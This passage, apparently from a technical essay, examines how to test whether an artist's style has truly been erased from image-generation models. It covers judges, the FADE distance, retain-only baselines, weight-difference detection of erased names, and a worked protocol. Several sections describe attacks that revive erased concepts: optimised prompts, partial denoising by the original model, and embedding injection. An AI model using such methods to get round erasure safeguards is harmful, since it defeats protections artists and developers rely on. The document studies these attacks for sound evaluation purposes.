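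A similarity score doesn't force the judge to pick a name, but it needs a threshold, and the proposed thresholds for CSD have no measured error rate. Many papers don't set a threshold. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), which erases Van Gogh, Picasso and Monet, treats a lower CLIP score as a stronger erasure. But a score can fall a long way and still be higher than it would be in a model that had never learned the style. Different scores can also rank methods differently. Lu and colleagues compared seven erasure methods, mostly on objects, and the method that came second by one classifier's count came last on CLIP similarity.

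### Why a strict judge makes an easy test

An attribution expert sounds like the most demanding judge available. But the expert's usual job is to keep fakes out, so a good one rejects a picture for small faults. In a test of removal, every rejection counts in the developer's favour. A follower of Morelli who checked the earlobes might reject all of a model's imitations before the erasure as well as after it, and the developer could then pass the test without changing anything. (The classifier that never ranked Leonardo first, even before his style was erased, had the same defect.)

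A tester can guard against this by measuring three rates with the same judge. Let $a$ be the share of pictures the judge accepts as the artist's style from the original model, $b$ the share from the altered model, and $c$ the share from a control, such as prompts with invented names. The share of the imitation that survives is then roughly

$$\frac{b-c}{a-c}$$

In Casper and colleagues' experiment, $a$ was 81.0% and $c$ was 8.6%. If an erasure lowered the rate to 15%, the surviving share would be 6.4 / 72.4, or about 9%. For an expert who accepts 1% of the original model's pictures and none of the control's, $a-c$ is only one percentage point. In a sample of 300 pictures, even a score of zero for the altered model would be a drop of only about three accepted pictures.

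A judge can also be too lenient. Someone who attributes any picture with flowing lines or acid green to McKernan would accept many of the control pictures, and might fail a model that had never seen McKernan's work. The best judge is one for whom $a$ and $c$ are far apart.

If the complaint is about lost commissions, the judges should be people who commission book covers. They should first see several of McKernan's own works, and they shouldn't know which model made which picture, because knowing that a model has been altered could change what they see. The testers should also keep the pictures so that others can judge them later. Van Meegeren's forged Vermeers convinced one generation but look wrong to the next, and future judges who have seen thousands of generated images may be stricter or more lenient than today's.

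### Comparing with a model that never learned the style

The tests so far look for the artist in the pictures. Cho and colleagues look for any difference between an altered model and a retain-only model. They call their measure FADE, for Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence. To compute it, they have the retain-only model make pictures for a prompt and ask how much more probable each one is under that model than under the altered one. They do the same in reverse with pictures from the altered model, and add the two averages:

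$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\!\left[\log\frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\!\left[\log\frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $p_r$ gives the probabilities under the retain-only model, and $p_u$ gives those under the altered ("unlearned") model. The score is zero when the two models are identical, and it has no upper limit.

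Suppose each model can make only two kinds of picture when prompted for a Van Gogh, wavy brown ones and plain ones. The retain-only model makes 80% wavy and 20% plain, and the altered model makes 20% wavy and 80% plain. Each half of the formula is then 0.8 × log 4 − 0.2 × log 4 = 0.83, so FADE is 1.66. Neither model produces a Van Gogh, but FADE is still above zero because it measures whether the altered model behaves as if it had never learned the style.

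A diffusion model doesn't directly output the probability of a picture. Cho and colleagues estimate how that probability differs between the two models by adding noise to the picture at 100 levels and comparing how accurately each model predicts the noise. They take the model with the smaller errors to be the one that assigns the picture a higher probability.

Four erasure methods were tested on three painters. The table's first column of figures gives the share of Van Gogh prompts whose pictures the classifier did not recognise as Van Gogh. The other columns give the distance from a retain-only model.

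| Model | Van Gogh not recognised | FADE, Van Gogh | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 0% | 108.2 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| A second retain-only model | 99% | 1.92 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 | 180.9 | 176.3 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 | 334.7 | 341.5 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 | 214.6 | 213.3 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 | 171.6 | 186.2 |

ESD passed the classifier test perfectly, but its distance from the retain-only model almost doubled, from 108.2 to 209.4. For comparison, two retain-only models that differed only in their random seeds were 1.92 apart. All four methods moved the model further from the retain-only model for all three painters. The classifier's result was still correct, since retain-only models also pass its test, at 99%. A model that lacks the style should pass, but many models that behave quite differently from it can pass too.

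The distances don't show how much of Van Gogh's style is left. SalUn and ESD ended up about equally far from the retain-only model, although his style was still recognisable in 74% of the pictures after SalUn and in none after ESD. SHS came closest, but the classifier then recognised only 51% of the pictures in other styles. Part of ESD's distance follows almost directly from its method, which trains a model to predict something other than the true noise when the prompt contains the artist's name, because FADE adds up errors in predicting noise. McKernan might be happy if typing McKernan's name produced a picture in no particular style, but that would worsen the developer's FADE score.

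FADE does account for the recognisable way models respond when they don't know something, which is clearest in Cho and colleagues' experiments with questions about made-up authors. Asked about the profession of one author's father, models that had never seen the answer guessed plausible jobs, such as dermatologist or videographer, and models with different seeds tended to favour the same guesses. One altered model instead repeated the word "narratives", and another sometimes replied that the subject was outside its understanding. These questions test facts, but a similar test could work for prose style. A language model that had never read H. G. Wells would presumably respond to his name with some ordinary kind of fiction, so gibberish or a refusal would show that someone had altered the model.

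The same experiments show that a test's result can depend heavily on its wording. After one method had supposedly erased 1% of the material, the benchmark's own score, for which zero is ideal, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still gave some of the original answers word for word. That score was based on paraphrases of the answers. When Cho and colleagues used the original wording instead, the score fell to −31.05.

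### How good was the comparison model?

Cho and colleagues' retain-only models started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained on Van Gogh's paintings. According to *UnlearnCanvas* (2024), the benchmark's images are 400 stock photographs, each restyled with the photo editor Fotor. The retain-only models' later training therefore left out images with Fotor's Van Gogh effect, rather than his paintings. The comparison fairly tests whether erasure undoes later training on those images, but it can't show how far a model erased with ESD is from one trained without Van Gogh's work.

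The small distance between retain-only models may also be misleading. They all began with the same weights, so they probably agree more than models trained from scratch would. Bogen and colleagues point out that even two models trained on the same data can give noticeably different outputs. If 1.92 is too low a baseline, some of the reported gap is ordinary variation. The baseline would have to be too low by a factor of about 100 to explain ESD's result, which seems unlikely to me, though the experiment doesn't rule it out.

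Another mismatch is that the retain-only models were trained without Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh, while each erasure targeted only one of them, so some of the distance could come from the other two painters. The measurements also used prompts that named the style, so a low score would not show that the models respond alike to a description of the style or an uploaded painting.

A better comparison model would take a lot of computing time. In *GUDA*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) retrained a model without each of 16 styles in turn to find out which style had contributed most to a given picture. They used the same benchmark and also started from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which kept the total time to about 46 hours. Erasing the styles instead of retraining took about nine hours, but the two methods agreed on the most important style for only 45.6% of the pictures. On a simpler set of small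 photographs in ten classes, where they trained the models from scratch, retraining took 208 hours and erasure took two, and the methods agreed 72.7% of the time.

So erasure is only a rough substitute for retraining, and using it here would be circular because the tester is trying to judge the erasure itself. No developer will retrain a large generator from scratch for every artist who asks, either.

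Even a true retain-only model may not show what a model would produce without an artist's influence. A developer accused of copying might retrain without McKernan's paintings, get similar pictures, and argue that the paintings had made no difference. Bogen and colleagues reject that kind of argument because copies and imitations of the excluded works may still be in the training data.

### What the weights reveal

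In October 2026 Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, showed that anyone with both the original and the altered weights can often work out which styles a developer tried to erase. Their program, TRACER, subtracts one set of weights from the other. If $\Delta W$ is the change in one layer and $x$ is the embedding of a candidate's name, then

$$x^{T}\,\Delta W^{T}\Delta W\,x = \lVert \Delta W x \rVert^2$$

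measures how much the edit changes that layer's response to the name. Names with unusually large values are the suspects. TRACER also discounts what all the names have in common and combines the evidence from many layers. After it picks one name, it looks for the next name that best explains the rest of the change.

Deng and colleagues tested the search on artists from earlier erasure papers, with 12 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a few more on newer models. The search had to identify every erased artist and nobody else. It succeeded every time in all settings except ESD with ten styles erased, where it succeeded 92% of the time. Some of the other settings had 20 styles erased at once. The search takes seconds and doesn't require generating any images, but it needs a list of candidates that includes the erased artists, and a longer list could make the task harder.

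This result shows which style the developer targeted, but not whether the model can still produce it. An edit would leave a mark at McKernan's name whether it only cut the link between the name and the style or destroyed the model's ability to produce the style. The mark does show that the model was edited rather than retrained without McKernan's paintings, but models made in these two ways might still behave alike.

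McKernan could use such a program to check that a company with public weights had at least tried to comply. Other people could use it to find out which artists had asked for removal, and some of them might then train adapters for those styles. Cho and colleagues describe a similar leak that doesn't require access to the weights. If a model gives style-free pictures only when a prompt names Van Gogh, users can guess that someone removed his style.

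### Two goals that pull apart

A developer who says that a style is gone could mean either that the model now behaves as if it had never seen the artist's work or that it can't imitate the artist. The first doesn't guarantee the second, though people tend to assume it does.

Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs from places like Disney World. When asked for Mickey Mouse, the model draws something that looks a lot like him. There is nothing to remove by the first standard, because the model was never trained on the unlicensed images, but it fails the second standard.

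Styles are even easier to reach indirectly, since the photograph model in *Opt-In Art* learned one from only about 22 paintings. A model retrained without McKernan's work could have a FADE score close to zero, yet a user with a folder of McKernan's paintings could still get it to produce convincing imitations within a day.

A model can also meet the second goal and miss the first. If it returned a grey square whenever a picture began to look like Art Nouveau, it couldn't imitate McKernan, but it wouldn't behave like a retain-only model. The conflict gets worse with some recent methods, which are designed to stop a model from relearning what they erased. A model never trained on McKernan's work would learn the style readily, so the better such a method works, the less its model resembles a retain-only model.

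The right goal depends on the artist's complaint. An artist who objects to the use of their work without consent wants the work's influence removed from the model, and may accept that the model can still produce something similar from other sources. An artist who is losing commissions cares about what clients can get from the model. If a settlement promises "removal" without saying which goal it means, a developer could meet one goal and report success to an artist who cared about the other.

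### How hard should a tester try?

If the goal is that the model can't imitate the artist, the test needs to limit how much effort the user can make, because a determined user can get almost any style out of almost any capable model. The choice of prompts alone can greatly change the result. In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a concept erased with ESD reappeared 26.5% of the time on ordinary prompts and 66.7% of the time on prompts optimised to bring it back. With RECELER, a method trained to resist such prompts, the figure was about 15% in both cases.

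Some tests go further and give the altered model part of the image. Lu and colleagues had the original model carry out the first five of 50 denoising steps and let the altered model finish. After erasure with UCE, this was enough to bring back Van Gogh's look. A model altered with another method withstood a search for embeddings that would revive the concept, but still filled in a missing part of *The Starry Night* recognisably. These results show that the altered models could still produce the look. They are less clear evidence that the models retained what they had learned about the style, because a model never trained on a Van Gogh might also continue swirls that were already in the image.

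Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, found internal patterns associated with a concept in the original model and added them to the altered model as it generated images. Objects often returned, but most styles showed little recovery. Seurat's style was the exception, perhaps because a detector can easily spot the texture of his dots. The added pattern comes from the original model, so a style that returns may come partly from the test itself. If a style doesn't return, the result shows only that this pattern, at this strength, didn't restore it.

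*Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) proposes measuring the least effort needed to make a frozen model produce the erased concept again. This measurement is more informative than a pass-or-fail result, but only when compared with the effort needed for a model that never learned the style.

In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured what he remembered of a forgotten list by how much faster he relearned it. A tester could do the same with a style. If $n_e$ is the number of paintings needed to teach the style to the erased model, and $n_0$ the number needed for a model that never had it, the saving is

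$$S = 1 - \frac{n_e}{n_0}$$

If the comparison model needs 20 paintings and the erased model needs 18, the saving is 10%, so the erasure left little behind. If the erased model needs four, the saving is 80%, and most of the style was still there. The tester should use the same number of training steps in each case, or could count steps instead of paintings.

A tester who can't afford to train a retain-only model could estimate $n_0$ from other artists. Several illustrators who work in a similar style could each supply paintings they have never put online, preferably in a manner they adopted only recently. The tester would then measure how many of these paintings the original model needs to learn each new style. Styles differ in difficulty, so the result would be a range, but it would at least come from styles the model had not learned by name.

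### What a test should specify

The details depend on whether the developer promised to remove the link with the name, the look, or the artist's way of working.

| | Link with the name | The look | The way of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | The name, misspellings, online handles and titles of works | All of these, plus plain descriptions and any reference pictures the service accepts | Subjects the artist has never painted |
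| **Judges** | People who have just seen real works by the artist | Buyers of similar work, who have also seen real works | The artist, and people who know the whole career |
| **What must survive** | All other names, and the look when a user describes it | The closest neighbours and the general style they share | The look, and other artists' ways of working |
| **Effort allowed** | Typing a prompt | Any effort that would not also teach the style to a model without it | The same, if anyone can measure it |

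For all three, the judges shouldn't know which model made a picture, and the tester should first show that the original model can do what the developer claims to have removed. The original model may not meet that condition for the way of working. If the artist sees only stock features in the original model's pictures, there is nothing to remove or test.

Testers need to choose the neighbours carefully. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tests related concepts at different levels, such as "vehicle" and "car", and checks whether an erasure makes attributes turn up on the wrong objects. For styles, a tester would want to know whether erasing McKernan's style weakens Art Nouveau, and whether acid colours start to appear in pictures of kitchens. A program can list the neighbours of a dog breed, but for an illustrator it would be better to ask the artist and a few colleagues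 which other artists' work people confuse with the illustrator's.

### A test for McKernan

Suppose the developer has promised to remove McKernan's look from a model with public weights. The tester writes 300 prompts with McKernan's name and another 300 that describe the style without the name, such as a request for a nymphlike woman in acid colours with Art Nouveau outlines. Some prompts ask for subjects unlike McKernan's usual ones, such as the subway platform. The original and altered models each make one picture per prompt, and the original also makes a set from prompts with invented names in place of McKernan's.

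Thirty people who commission book covers look at several real McKernans. They then see the generated pictures in random order, mixed with real work by other Art Nouveau illustrators. For each picture, they say whether they would accept it if they had asked someone for a McKernan. Suppose they accept 60% of the original model's pictures for the name prompts, 10% of the pictures for prompts with invented names, and 12% of the altered model's pictures. The surviving share is (12 − 10) / (60 − 10), or 4%. If they had accepted only 11% of the original model's pictures for the name prompts, the tester would have to find other judges or conclude that the model had never imitated McKernan well.

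Showing that a model produces no acceptable pictures takes a large sample. If a tester finds none in 300, the true rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate a user could get one by making a hundred pictures and keeping the best.

The description prompts need their own standard because some of them fit other artists too, and would produce an acceptable picture even from a model that had never seen McKernan's work. If the altered model does no better on these prompts than would be expected from Art Nouveau in general, the developer has done what it can without removing the general style for everyone. That level is hard to estimate without a retain-only model. One option is to write prompts describing the work of the illustrators who supplied unseen paintings, and count how often the original model produces a picture acceptable as theirs.

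The tester also checks Mucha, Art Nouveau as a whole and perhaps ten living illustrators, and reports each result separately, because an average could hide the loss of one person's style. The illustrators should see their own results, because they never asked for the erasure and are the people most likely to notice if it has changed what the model produces when prompted with their names.

The effort test comes last. The tester trains adapters for the altered model on five, ten and 20 of McKernan's paintings and compares the results with those for the unseen illustrators. If the altered model can learn McKernan's style from five paintings, while the original model needs 15 or 20 to learn a new illustrator's, the developer has mostly hidden McKernan's style. If the altered model also needs about 15 or 20, little of the style is left to recover. McKernan would have to consent to this test, because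 it involves teaching a generator to imitate McKernan several more times, and would have to trust the tester to delete the adapters afterwards.
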